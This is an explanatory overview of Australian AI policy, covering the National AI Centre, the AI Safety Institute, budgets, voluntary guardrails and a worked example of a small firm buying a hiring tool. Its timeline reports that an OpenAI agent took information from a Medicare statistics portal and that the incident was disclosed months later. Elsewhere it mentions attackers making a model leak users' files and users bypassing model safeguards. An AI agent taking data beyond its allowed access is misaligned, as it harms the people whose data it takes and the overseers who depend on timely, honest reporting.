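# Australia's AI policy: the National AI Centre, the promotion of AI adoption and the management of AI risk

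## Who makes AI policy in Australia and what they are balancing

Australia's AI policy consists of the plans, laws, agencies and voluntary guidance with which its governments try to speed up the use of artificial intelligence and limit its harms. Australia has no general AI Act. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary guidance, beginning with the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, and on technology-neutral laws, such as consumer and privacy law, which govern conduct or outcomes whatever tool someone uses. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian AI Standards backed by legislation, which ministers intend to bring to Parliament in early 2027. As of early December 2026, the standards have no legal force.

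Australian governments want businesses, public bodies and other organisations to use AI in their work, and they also want to manage its risks. Those risks range from an unfair automated decision about someone's welfare payment to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, national breakdown or lasting loss of human control. The federal government's position is that it gives up little by pursuing both aims at once. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, then assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, called the trade-off between regulation and innovation "smaller than you might think". Critics doubt that the government has the balance right. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, by Selen Dogan Kosterit (2026), quotes Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation and governance, who wants safety to "lead,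 not follow". The disagreement is partly about institutions, because different bodies hold the money, the technical expertise and the legal powers.

### Who does what in the federal government

The current division of labour comes largely from the National AI Plan, the federal policy of 2 December 2025. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), leaves agencies and regulators responsible for finding and dealing with AI harms in their own fields, while a new AI Safety Institute provides technical advice. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech announcing the AI Standards, Albanese (2026) said the response had until then gone "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The same day, he set up an Office of AI in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI* page, the office's job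 is to coordinate agencies to design and legislate the standards, and to bring together the AI work of other ministers.

| Body | Parent | Task | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre (the Centre) | Industry department; CSIRO until 1 July 2024 | Guidance, training and worked examples for organisations that adopt AI | None; advice only |
| Data61 | CSIRO, the national science agency | Digital research, including AI | None |
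| Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) | Federal government | Policy on AI adoption, industry and safety | None of its own over AI users; advises ministers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute (the Institute) | Industry department | Tests models, monitors risks, advises regulators | None; advice only |
| Office of AI | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Coordinates the design of the AI Standards | None announced |
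| Department of Home Affairs | Federal government | National security policy on AI | Sets security requirements for federal agencies |
| Treasury | Federal government | Consumer law policy; AI and productivity | Advises; regulators enforce |
| Attorney-General's Department | Federal government | Privacy, copyright, automated decisions by federal agencies | Advises and prepares reforms |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Federal government | Policy on how federal agencies use AI | Sets rules for federal agencies |
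| Sector regulators, such as the Therapeutic Goods Administration (medical devices), the prudential and securities regulators (finance) and the eSafety Commissioner (online harm) | Several portfolios | Apply existing law to AI in their sectors | Yes, under existing law |
| Parliamentary committees | Parliament | Hold inquiries and recommend changes | Can call witnesses; recommendations bind nobody |

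Most of the legal power therefore lies with regulators whose powers apply whether or not AI is involved. The Centre, the Institute and the Office of AI cannot order a company to do anything. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* describes the Centre's guidance as non-binding, and Charlton says that the Institute works with regulators "without being a regulator itself". However, Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in IDM in July 2026 that the Office of AI's role, resources and powers were unclear.

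Home Affairs and the Digital Transformation Agency can set requirements, but their AI policies apply to the federal government's own agencies. For example, Home Affairs recently issued a security advisory on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (Australia has no fixed legal definition yet). According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Home Affairs told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics and said they did not need the most advanced models to defend themselves.

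The government plans to add a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies. Under the design ministers announced in November 2026, the regulator would enforce the rules and the Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Parliament has not yet legislated for the plan.

Parliament has examined AI several times. The Parliament of Australia lists inquiries into generative AI in education and into AI adoption, both of which reported in 2024. Its public accounts committee asked for a permanent statutory joint committee to give Parliament continuous oversight of AI. In August 2026 the two houses instead created a temporary committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Joint Committee), with a deadline of 30 November. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), its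 final report again recommends a standing committee, along with 45 other changes, none of which alters the law by itself. Governments can be slow to reply to such reports. The Senate's committee on AI adoption finished in November 2024, and the government tabled its reply, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026), about sixteen months later.

### What the states and territories control

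The six states and two territories hold much of the power over AI's physical infrastructure, especially planning and approvals for data centres. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), describes approval functions as shared across governments. National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, had discussed the matter in August. Its communiqué, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), commits the federal government to legislation that will complement state and territory processes without duplicating them.

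In July 2026 South Australia was the only state with a dedicated framework for data centres, according to Anadolu Agency's *We should not treat AI as a threat* (2026). The Northern Territory's government called federal plans to prevent new gas-fuelled power stations an "overreach". Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* treats this dispute as a sign that the states may not follow federal policy. By contrast, the Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, argues in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* that differences between state rules too often hold back investment, and that one state could take the benefits of data centres or avoid their costs at the country's expense.

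States also decide how their own public services use AI. The Government of South Australia's *A collaborative approach to developing a strategy for public service AI futures* invited residents and businesses to comment on a strategy for that state's public service. The states also have a say in some of the laws that federal policy relies on. When Treasury's review of AI and consumer law found minor points to clarify, the federal government committed to consulting all eight states and territories before making the changes.

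### From the 2021 plan to the Joint Committee's report

Federal policy moved towards binding rules in 2024, away from them in December 2025 and back towards legislation in July 2026. In 2024 the target was high-risk uses of AI, those that can seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. In 2026 it shifted first to data centres and model training, and then to frontier AI companies.

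- 2021: The federal government publishes its AI Action Plan and founds the Centre inside CSIRO.
- 2023: The government begins to consult the public on safe and responsible AI.
- 26 March 2024: The Senate sets up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence.
- 1 July 2024: The Centre moves to the industry department.
- September 2024: The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) releases a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposes mandatory guardrails, ten duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.
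- November 2024: The Senate committee asks for a dedicated law on high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.
- May 2025: Tim Ayres replaces Ed Husic, who had driven the guardrails proposal, as industry minister.
- October 2025: Treasury finds existing consumer law broadly fit to deal with AI.
- 25 November 2025: Ayres announces the Institute, with a start by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*.
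- 2 December 2025: The government publishes the National AI Plan and sets the mandatory guardrails aside.
- February 2026: The government scraps an AI expert advisory body that it had spent 15 months convening.
- March 2026: The government publishes its expectations for large AI data centres.
- 1 April 2026: The government responds to the Senate committee's 2024 report.
- May 2026: Australia signs agreements with the British and Canadian AI safety institutes.
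- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent takes information from a Medicare statistics portal, an incident that the company reports to the government only in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces the AI Standards and sets up the Office of AI.
- 20 July 2026: Six ministers publish a list of AI consumer safety priorities.
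- 20 August 2026: Both houses of Parliament appoint the Joint Committee.
- 26 August 2026: National Cabinet discusses the planned AI laws.
- September 2026: The prime minister's department opens its consultation on data centres and AI training.
- 12 October 2026: The Joint Committee sends the prime minister its early recommendations.
- 10 November 2026: Ministers announce that the AI Standards will include safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, still only proposals, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses.
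- 30 November 2026: The Joint Committee's final report falls due; it is public by 2 December.

### Three things called "AI safety"

Australian documents use the phrase "AI safety" for at least three kinds of work, and a promise to do more of one kind is not necessarily a promise to do more of another.

In guidance for business, the phrase mostly refers to safe use by the organisations that adopt AI. As part of adopting it well, a firm should know which AI systems it runs, check that they work, make someone accountable for them and be open with customers. For example, a company that makes an advertisement with AI might label the image or embed a watermark in it, as the Centre recommends.

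Ministers also use "AI safety" to mean protecting consumers and workers. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, July 2026) lists a digital duty of care for AI companies, privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer law and automated decisions by federal agencies. One practice under examination is retail surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses what it knows about a customer to set the price that customer sees. The customer may be at risk without having chosen to use AI.

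Preventing catastrophic harm from frontier AI is a separate task. One such harm is Charlton's example of dangerous biological knowledge spreading to non-state actors. A shop or hospital that uses AI can do little about that danger, so the work falls to the few companies that build the most capable models, those who test these models, and security agencies. Home Affairs, for instance, has coordinated a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI.

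The government's own categories do not match these three. Charlton speaks of two "horizons", everyday harms and frontier risks, but his frontier risks include chatbots' capacity to shape what millions of people believe, which could be serious without being catastrophic. The industry department separates upstream risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, from downstream harms, which are the effects on people when someone uses the system. The Institute has to cover both. An upstream flaw could lead to a wrong refund or to a disaster.

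Fraser objects that the July priorities were mostly old initiatives, some of them years overdue, and that they "sit uneasily" under the heading of AI safety. None of the five deals directly with catastrophic risk, though according to the same release the Institute has begun to test frontier systems. To compare the effort that goes into adoption with the effort that goes into safety, one must first decide which kind of safety to count.

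### How the two aims could compete, and how they could help each other

A trade-off exists where more of one aim costs some of the other. Adoption and risk management could compete in three main ways.

The simplest trade-offs involve money and staff. Unless the total budget grows, money that the industry department spends on training small businesses to use AI can't be spent on testing models. The Institute's budget is $29.9 million over four years, which Fraser considers far too small for the tasks the government has given it. Skilled people may be scarcer than money, because a specialist who can test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour could also work for a bank, helping it install one. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the plan for a new regulator by asking where its staff would come from.

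When ministers and business groups talk about the cost of regulation, they usually mean the cost of compliance. A duty to test, document or report takes time to meet, and an organisation might delay adopting AI, or not adopt it at all, to avoid that work. Albanese made a similar argument when he warned that trying to legislate for every possible risk could leave Australia without the investment it wants. How much of the cost reaches adopters would depend on who has to comply. The guardrails proposed in 2024 would have applied to organisations that deploy AI in high-risk settings as well as to developers. A rule for frontier AI companies would impose no direct cost on a suburban accounting firm, but it could still affect the firm if a developer raised its prices or kept its newest model out of Australia. Rules might also lower costs. The industry department reports that businesses are often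 unsure of their liability when they adopt AI, and a clear rule could remove some of that doubt.

Ministerial attention is also limited, and it is harder to measure. Ayres and Charlton are responsible for both the Centre and the Institute. The Office of AI has to handle electricity, water, copyright and AI training as well as safety, and any time officials spend negotiating grid connections with the states is unavailable for incident reporting. These tasks could compete for attention even if safety funding were fully secure.

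The aims could support each other mainly through public trust. Charlton argues that Australians have little trust in AI, that people avoid tools they distrust, and that visible harm would make them warier still, so safeguards that prevent harm should lead to more use. Rowland and colleagues likewise call safety and innovation "complementary goals". For this to work, people would have to notice the safeguards, and the safeguards would have to address what people fear. A patient might be more willing to accept an AI diagnosis after a regulator has checked the device, but she might not be reassured by a test for biological weapons knowledge on a model she has never heard of.

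Promoting AI could also improve safety. At the November announcement, Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that government should be able to use AI to find weaknesses in its systems before others do, which would make adoption by public agencies a security measure. On investment, the Joint Committee proposes that Australian agencies should get early access to frontier models that companies train in Australia. A single policy could have several of these effects at once. For example, a reporting duty might take an official away from an adoption program, add to a developer's costs and make a hospital more willing to buy the product. Its net effect on adoption would depend on the size of each effect.

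## The National AI Centre, inside CSIRO and after it

The National AI Centre moved from CSIRO to the industry department on 1 July 2024, as CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* confirms. People often still describe it as part of CSIRO, where it spent its first two and a half years, partly because older articles direct readers to CSIRO's website for the Centre's work. Since the move, the Centre has promoted AI adoption from inside the department that advises ministers on AI's risks.

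### A small share of the 2021 money

The Centre came out of *Australia's AI Action Plan*, a $124.1 million program that Scott Morrison's Coalition government published in June 2021. That year's budget set aside $53.8 million for the Centre and four AI and Digital Capability Centres, according to a ministerial speech archived by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The capability centres were separate, industry-run bodies meant to turn Australian AI research into commercial products.

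Almost a year later the government awarded those four centres $44 million, according to iTnews' *Four industry-run AI centres to share in $44m*. Subtracting that from the announced total leaves about $9.8 million for the Centre, or roughly $2.5 million a year over the four years of funding that FST Media reported. This inference assumes that the total stayed the same between the two announcements. It is still a better guide than press reports that credited the Centre with the whole sum, such as Government News' reference to a "$54 million National AI Centre". CSIRO had much more to spend on training specialists, with $47.3 million for scholarships in AI and other emerging technologies, according to the government release reproduced in Ananova's *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future* (2021).

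Melissa Price, then minister for science and technology, launched the Centre on 14 December 2021 to coordinate the country's AI expertise and help small and medium-sized businesses find the people, knowledge and tools they needed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched* describes its purpose as unlocking AI's potential for business. In Process Online's *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2022), Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, hoped that Australia would lead the world in ethical AI. The launch release mentions no work on dangerous models, but it came out almost a year before ChatGPT.

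The first director, Stela Solar, came from Microsoft, where she had been global director of AI sales and strategy. Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive at the time, wanted her to help close the gap between industry and Australia's AI scientists.

### What the Centre did in CSIRO

While it was part of CSIRO, the Centre worked mainly to connect organisations involved in AI. It built an online directory, the AI Ecosystem Discoverability Platform, where Australian AI companies could ask to be listed. A manufacturer that wanted software to inspect its products, for example, might look there for a local supplier. The Centre also published two reports on the Australian AI industry, in February and December 2023. The Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a membership-based think tank, joined it as a foundation partner.

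The Centre's work on risk focused on responsible use. It set up the Responsible AI Network, which organisations could join voluntarily, and issued a report on putting the government's 2019 AI Ethics Principles into practice. The Centre's old web page, CSIRO's *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, also lists workshops, think tanks, a listening tour and an AI month.

In a sign-up form on the same page, the Centre asked organisations that used AI to rate their "maturity" on a five-step scale, from exploring AI to using it to transform the business. The form had no question about systems that had failed or harmed someone. That is perhaps natural for a mailing list, but it also fits the Centre's job of moving more organisations up the scale. The page lists activities but not results, such as how many firms found a supplier through the directory or changed their practices after a workshop,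 so it is poor evidence of whether the work succeeded.

The Labor government that took office in 2022 kept the Centre going. Its 2023 budget put $102.2 million over five years into helping businesses use quantum technology and AI. Part of that money extended the Centre and its support for responsible use, according to SmartCompany.

### The 2024 budget and the move to the department

The May 2024 budget contained a $39.9 million package for the "safe and responsible" adoption of AI. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) breaks it into three parts:

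- $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" Centre and a new AI advisory body, both in the industry department
- $15.7 million over two years for policy work, including reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law
- $2.6 million over three years for national security risks related to AI

The budget does not divide the $21.6 million between the Centre and the advisory body, so the Centre's share is unknown. The package gave the two bodies about eight times as much as it allocated to national security risks. That ratio somewhat overstates the tilt towards adoption, because the advisory body was meant to consider risks and the policy money also paid for work on the rules. Technology industry associations called the package, which averaged about $8 million a year, "negligible", Information Age reported.

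Neither CSIRO's notice of the move nor iTnews' budget report gives a reason for it beyond the government's wish to "reshape" the Centre. One plausible reason is that the department was then developing both the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the proposed guardrails, so the move put the people who advised businesses on AI in the same department as the people drafting rules for those businesses.

The move changed who directs the Centre's staff. CSIRO is a statutory agency with its own board, whereas a department works directly for its ministers. The difference is easy to overstate, because Ed Husic, as minister for industry and science, was responsible for both organisations. But the Centre now takes part in the department's internal policy work. Officials consulted it for both the November 2025 and February 2026 ministerial briefings on the new AI Safety Institute, according to *Establishing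 the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a set of briefings released under freedom of information law.

Being close to policy can make the Centre's guidance more useful, because officials who worked on a change in the law can help the Centre explain it to businesses. However, a unit inside a department is badly placed to criticise its minister's policy in public. The Centre also lost its place among Data61's researchers, who could have warned it early where a technology was likely to fail.

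Research may have received less help as a result. In its *Submission* to the Joint Committee, the Australian Academy of Science argued that the government supports the uptake of AI in business but has not given research the same attention. It asked the Centre and other federal bodies to support national coordination of AI uptake in research as a priority. The academy represents scientists, so it has an interest in more support for research. Still, its request is telling because the Centre's first task in 2021 was to coordinate the nation's AI expertise.

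Lee Hickin, the reshaped Centre's director, also came from Microsoft, where he had spent 18 years over two periods. He was chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia from 2018 to 2023 and then led its work on AI technology and policy in Asia, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. Husic welcomed his appointment in early 2025, calling him "an ideal fit" because he understood how industry could use AI and had worked with government on AI policy.

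Such appointments raise an obvious concern because Microsoft sells AI products to the businesses that the Centre advises. Federal agencies were also running a large trial of its Copilot assistant when the 2024 budget came out. A director with Hickin's background might overrate the benefits of such products or see risk mainly as a seller does. He might also know better than a career official where they fail and which of a seller's promises to doubt. His career is not evidence that the Centre's advice favours Microsoft. Such evidence would have to come from the advice itself or from how the Centre handles conflicts of interest.

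### The advisory body that never sat

The other half of the $21.6 million budget line was for a permanent AI advisory body, which was never established. In January 2024 the government had set up a temporary AI Expert Group, with 12 members from industry, universities and the law, according to Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment*. The permanent body was to build on that group's work, which included advice on the mandatory guardrails, and provide independent advice from civil society, industry and academia on AI's opportunities and risks.

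The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group* (2024) lists a 3 June 2024 submission to Husic on the selection process and a 25 June submission with an "amended timeframe". By February 2025 the department had narrowed 275 applicants to 12 nominees, and Husic had asked them for the paperwork needed to appoint them. The nominees then heard nothing for six months, during which Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister.

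The government had dropped the body by August 2025, although press reports have dated its end to December 2025 or February 2026. *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026) quotes a 7 August email in which an adviser to Ayres asked the department when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department proposed telling everyone who had applied, but the minister's office agreed to tell only the 12 nominees, not the more than 260 other applicants.

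The decision became public later. In December 2025 the department told Jane Hume, a Liberal senator, in a written answer that appointments to the body would "not proceed", according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The Australian Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) records that on 3 February 2026 the Senate ordered Ayres to produce documents about the body by 25 February. Evans published the emails on 24 February. Ayres's reply to the order, a letter to the Senate's president, is dated 1 April, according to the Australian Senate's *Documents presented out of sitting* (2026).

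The often-quoted cost of $200,000 is rounded up from $188,337 and covers only the search. Information Age reports that the department spent the money on advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process. The 15 months run from the May 2024 budget to the August 2025 decision. Evans also calls it a "$21.6 million AI Advisory Body", but that sum was also for the Centre, and the body never had any members.

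The government's explanation changed. In August 2025, officials' talking points said that AI was evolving rapidly and that the government needed to reconsider how it obtained expert advice. They cited economic reform roundtables and the Productivity Commission's inquiries as ways it was already hearing from experts. By December, a spokesperson for Ayres was saying that a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the body, and the government was presenting the new AI Safety Institute as part of that approach. Ministers may already have been planning the Institute in August, but they did not announce it until 25 November, more than three months after deciding to drop the body, and there was no public replacement in between.

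Critics disagreed about what the country had lost. In *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (2025), Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, accused Ayres of giving unions a privileged place in AI policy while leaving companies "voiceless". David Pocock, an independent senator, thought industry already had too much influence and urged ministers to listen to independent researchers and civil society. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had sat on the temporary expert group, feared Australia would miss its chance to prevent harm, as he believed it had with social media.

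Hawke and Pocock may both have had a point, since the body was supposed to include both business and its critics. The Institute gives the government technical staff who can test AI systems, which a part-time panel could hardly do, but it doesn't give outside experts a permanent role in the process. Ayres told reporters that he had "no apprehensions" about the department's ability to give him frank advice, according to AAP. Officials may well give such advice in private, but an independent body could have disagreed with the minister in public. The government would still have chosen the body's members, though, and could have kept some of its advice confidential.

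### What CSIRO still does on AI risk

CSIRO kept Data61 when the Centre left, and so kept a role in the science of AI risk. Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, represented Australia on the expert advisory panel for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence by independent experts from many countries. The panel consists of nominees from the 30 countries invited to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its members advise the report's chair on content and promote the findings at home. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed Australia as "awaiting nomination" on 4 July 2025, so Australia was slow to fill its seat, or at least to tell the organisers.

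The report covers subjects well beyond the Centre's usual business advice, including AI malfunctions, malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and effects on whole systems such as the labour market. It also considers whether AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate sharply before 2030. Zhu's seat therefore gave a CSIRO scientist a say in how governments understand advanced AI, but no authority over Australian policy. The report recommends no specific policies. The department also lists four other Australian contributors, from civil society and industry: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy.

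How much CSIRO can do in future depends partly on its budget, which the Senate's Economics References Committee was examining in April 2026. The federal industry department now has a unit for testing frontier models, but the government still needs scientists elsewhere who can check that unit's methods. CSIRO is a natural place for some of them, whether or not it runs a program to help businesses adopt AI.

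### The limits of the Centre's mandate

The Centre has never had legal power over companies. The government created it through one budget and later moved it through another, and both times gave it no authority to inspect systems, demand information or impose penalties.

The Centre has never had the job of assessing frontier AI. It was founded to coordinate expertise and help businesses, and CSIRO's page described its aim as boosting the "exploration and adoption" of AI. According to the February 2026 briefing to Charlton, released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Institute does the technical work. It then passes its findings to the Centre, which turns them into guidance for industry and information for the public.

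The Centre has a part in the government's work on frontier AI, as its "primary channel" to businesses and the public. The department chose it because it already had the networks and communication platforms. The Institute therefore doesn't have to build its own audience, and the briefing says that it will not offer a public advisory service. Warnings about advanced AI will usually reach businesses through a body whose main purpose is to help them use AI. A careful adviser can help businesses use AI and also warn them about its risks, but the Centre has to rely on the Institute's technical judgement, and it may be tempted to soften a warning that would put businesses off.

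Suppose the Institute found that attackers could make a popular model reveal its users' confidential files. The Centre could tell businesses about the flaw and suggest how they could protect themselves. Neither body could order the developer to fix the model or take it off the market.

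## The Centre's voluntary guidance and adoption programs

The Centre tries to increase AI adoption and make it safer by advising and training organisations and surveying their practices. Its main product is a set of instructions for how organisations can manage AI. The first version, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), came out on 5 September 2024. The second, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), followed on 21 October 2025. The title now refers to "adoption" instead of "safety", but the contents changed less than the new title suggests.

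### The ten guardrails of 2024

The department wrote the Standard mainly for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. It left most of the advice for developers, who build the systems, until later. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, the advice to an organisation comes down to this:

1. **Accountability.** Put a senior person in charge of AI, write a strategy and train staff. Leaders cannot hand this responsibility to a supplier.
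2. **Risk management.** Work out what harm each use could do and how much risk is acceptable, and repeat the exercise when the use changes.
3. **Data and security.** Know where the system's data came from, and protect both the data and the system.
4. **Testing.** Decide in advance what result is good enough, test against it before launch and keep watching afterwards.
5. **Human control.** Give a competent person the authority and the means to step in.
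6. **Disclosure.** Tell people when AI helps to decide something about them, talks to them or produces what they are looking at.
7. **Challenge.** Give the people affected a way to contest a decision or the use of AI itself.
8. **Supply chain.** Exchange information with suppliers and customers about data, models and faults.
9. **Records.** Keep an inventory of AI systems and enough documents for an outsider to check the other guardrails.
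10. **Stakeholders.** Ask the people whom the system will affect what they need, look for bias and make the system accessible.

These headings cover more than 100 numbered actions, many of which are instructions to document something. An organisation has to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the Standard completely. The department often uses the word "must", but the Standard creates no new legal duties.

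The guardrails are voluntary, but they could still bind some suppliers through their contracts with buyers. Most deployers buy their AI from someone else, so the department attached purchasing advice to most of the guardrails, telling buyers to cover matters such as data security, oversight and complaints in their contracts.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that the first nine guardrails closely matched the duties that the government was then proposing to make mandatory. The tenth proposed duty was to carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. The department therefore presented the Standard partly as preparation for future law. That reason to adopt it weakened when the government set the mandatory version aside.

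### Six practices in place of ten guardrails

The Centre started on a new version of the Standard in late 2024, and in July 2025 it engaged the Gradient Institute, a research body in Sydney, to help write it. Technical experts and companies already advanced in AI had told the Centre that they valued the Standard as a benchmark, but most of industry wanted something shorter and more practical. The Centre responded with two versions of the same six practices.

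The beginners' version, *Foundations*, is for organisations such as small businesses and charities. It contains 30 actions and marks 13 as the place to start. The technical version has 74 numbered actions, many with several parts, and labels those meant particularly for developers or deployers.

| Practice (2025) | First steps for a beginner | Guardrails it took over |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Name a senior owner; write an AI policy | 1, parts of 5 and 8 |
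| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out whom the system could affect; open a channel for complaints | 7 and 10 |
| Measure and manage risks | Screen for uses that need extra attention | 2 |
| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems; disclose the use of AI | 6, 9 and most of 8 |
| Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing; test before use and monitor afterwards; extend data and security rules to AI | 3 and 4 |
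| Maintain human control | Match human oversight to the stakes; make sure someone can pause or override the system | 5 |

According to the National AI Centre, every practice in the 2024 Standard survives in the technical version. A table at the end is meant to match each old clause to its replacement, but some of the replacements listed don't exist. For example, the table lists clauses 3.5.2 and 4.5.2, although the third practice ends at section 3.4 and the fourth at section 4.4. An organisation that built its procedures on the Standard therefore has to match some of the clauses itself.

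Some of the advice also changed. In 2024 the department warned organisations not to let the benefits of AI distract them from its possible harms. In 2025 the Centre asked them to consider the consequences of not deploying a system as well as the risks. That is reasonable, because people can be biased too, such as a tired manager reading 200 job applications, but it also gives organisations that want to deploy a system another reason to do so. The Centre also dropped the 2024 instruction that a system's developers should not lead its audit. For riskier uses and general-purpose systems, it now asks for an independent review of the testing, but allows people inside the organisation to carry out that review.

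The largest addition is for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Centre advises them to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or give out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can bypass the models' safeguards. It also advises them to share their assessments of dangerous capabilities with customers, researchers and regulators. The adoption guidance addresses catastrophic risk more directly than the ten guardrails did.

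### A firm of 30 buys a hiring tool

Suppose a freight company with 30 staff buys a tool that scores job applications and proposes a shortlist. The National AI Centre says such a tool could do far more harm than, say, software that suggests when to reorder stock. A biased tool could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices.

The company would start by putting a senior manager, probably the owner in a firm this small, in charge of all its AI and naming someone accountable for the hiring tool. It would write a short AI policy and record the tool's purpose, known limits, test results, risks and next review date in a register. It would also list the groups the tool might treat unfairly, such as older applicants or parents returning to work, and agree with the supplier on who fixes which faults. One of the Centre's screening questions is whether a system's output has a legal or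 other significant effect on a person. The hiring tool's output does, so it would need more than the basic checks.

Testing the tool is harder. The company would ask the supplier for evidence that it works and compare that evidence with the company's own standards. It might also run 100 old applications through the tool, half from men and half from women. If the tool shortlisted 15 of the men and 10 of the women, the result would prove very little, because even a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time by chance. A supplier with thousands of applications from many customers could settle the question, but a company of 30 would have too few. Checking the tool against the company's past choices would be unreliable too, since those may have been biased. For a use like this, the Centre suggests considering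 a third party to test the system before launch, after major changes and at regular intervals, though an outside tester would also need enough data.

The company would tell applicants that AI helps choose the shortlist. Rejected applicants would get an explanation they could understand and a way to challenge the result.

For high-stakes decisions the Centre recommends mandatory human review, so a manager would decide whom to interview. She would need to know where the tool tends to fail and have the authority to overrule it or switch it off. If she read only the applications the tool recommended, nobody would review the rejections, but reading a random sample of them would catch some of the mistakes. The company would also keep a way to hire without the tool, in case it breaks down.

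The Centre cannot penalise the company if it does none of this, but existing law still applies. The company could breach anti-discrimination law, including the Fair Work Act, if the tool excludes people because of their age, sex, disability or another protected attribute. New privacy provisions on some automated decisions also take effect on 10 December 2026. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain, so a company that hides its tool may have less trouble in the short run than one that discloses it. But if someone did complain, the company would have no test results or records to defend itself with.

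### Courses, advice centres and partners

A freight company is unlikely to work through 74 numbered actions without help, so the government also funds people to provide it. A network of AI Adopt centres, separate from the capability centres funded in 2021, trains small and medium-sized businesses. TAFE NSW, a public vocational college, offers a short course, "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists among the Centre's initiatives. *Small business in the driver's seat of Australia's AI shift*, from NAB, one of Australia's largest banks, also lists the Digital Solutions program as a source of tailored advice. The Centre offers templates for an AI policy and a register.

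The Centre relies on partners to reach people who might never visit a government website. It works with Infoxchange to help not-for-profits use AI safely, according to the National AI Centre's *News and Insights*. In August 2026 it announced that it and NAB would offer AI education to small businesses and their staff. The bank's research had found that one in five small and medium-sized businesses using AI reported "transformational" improvements, which means most did not, and that workforce readiness scored only 3.8 out of 10. The National AI Centre's *Building AI capability through collaboration* cites the low readiness score as the reason for more training.

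There is more evidence of how many people these efforts reach than of what they achieve. In its review of 2025, the Gradient Institute counts more than 27,000 interactions with AI guidance materials and more than 140 not-for-profits reached through its education programs. The institute produced these figures itself, and people can interact with the materials without naming an accountable manager or testing a tool. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports a stronger sign of interest, that nearly 250 organisations completed an online self-assessment of their AI practices. Fifth Quadrant is a research company that built the self-assessment and also runs the Centre's main surveys.

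### Is adoption 43% or 12%?

Since May 2024 the Centre has tracked adoption through a monthly survey of 400 businesses with up to 500 employees. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* gives the wording. An owner or decision-maker picks the statement that best describes the business:

- it uses AI broadly
- it uses AI in a limited part of the business
- it is in the process of implementing AI
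- it intends to implement AI within 12 months
- it has no such intention
- it is not aware of how to use AI
- don't know

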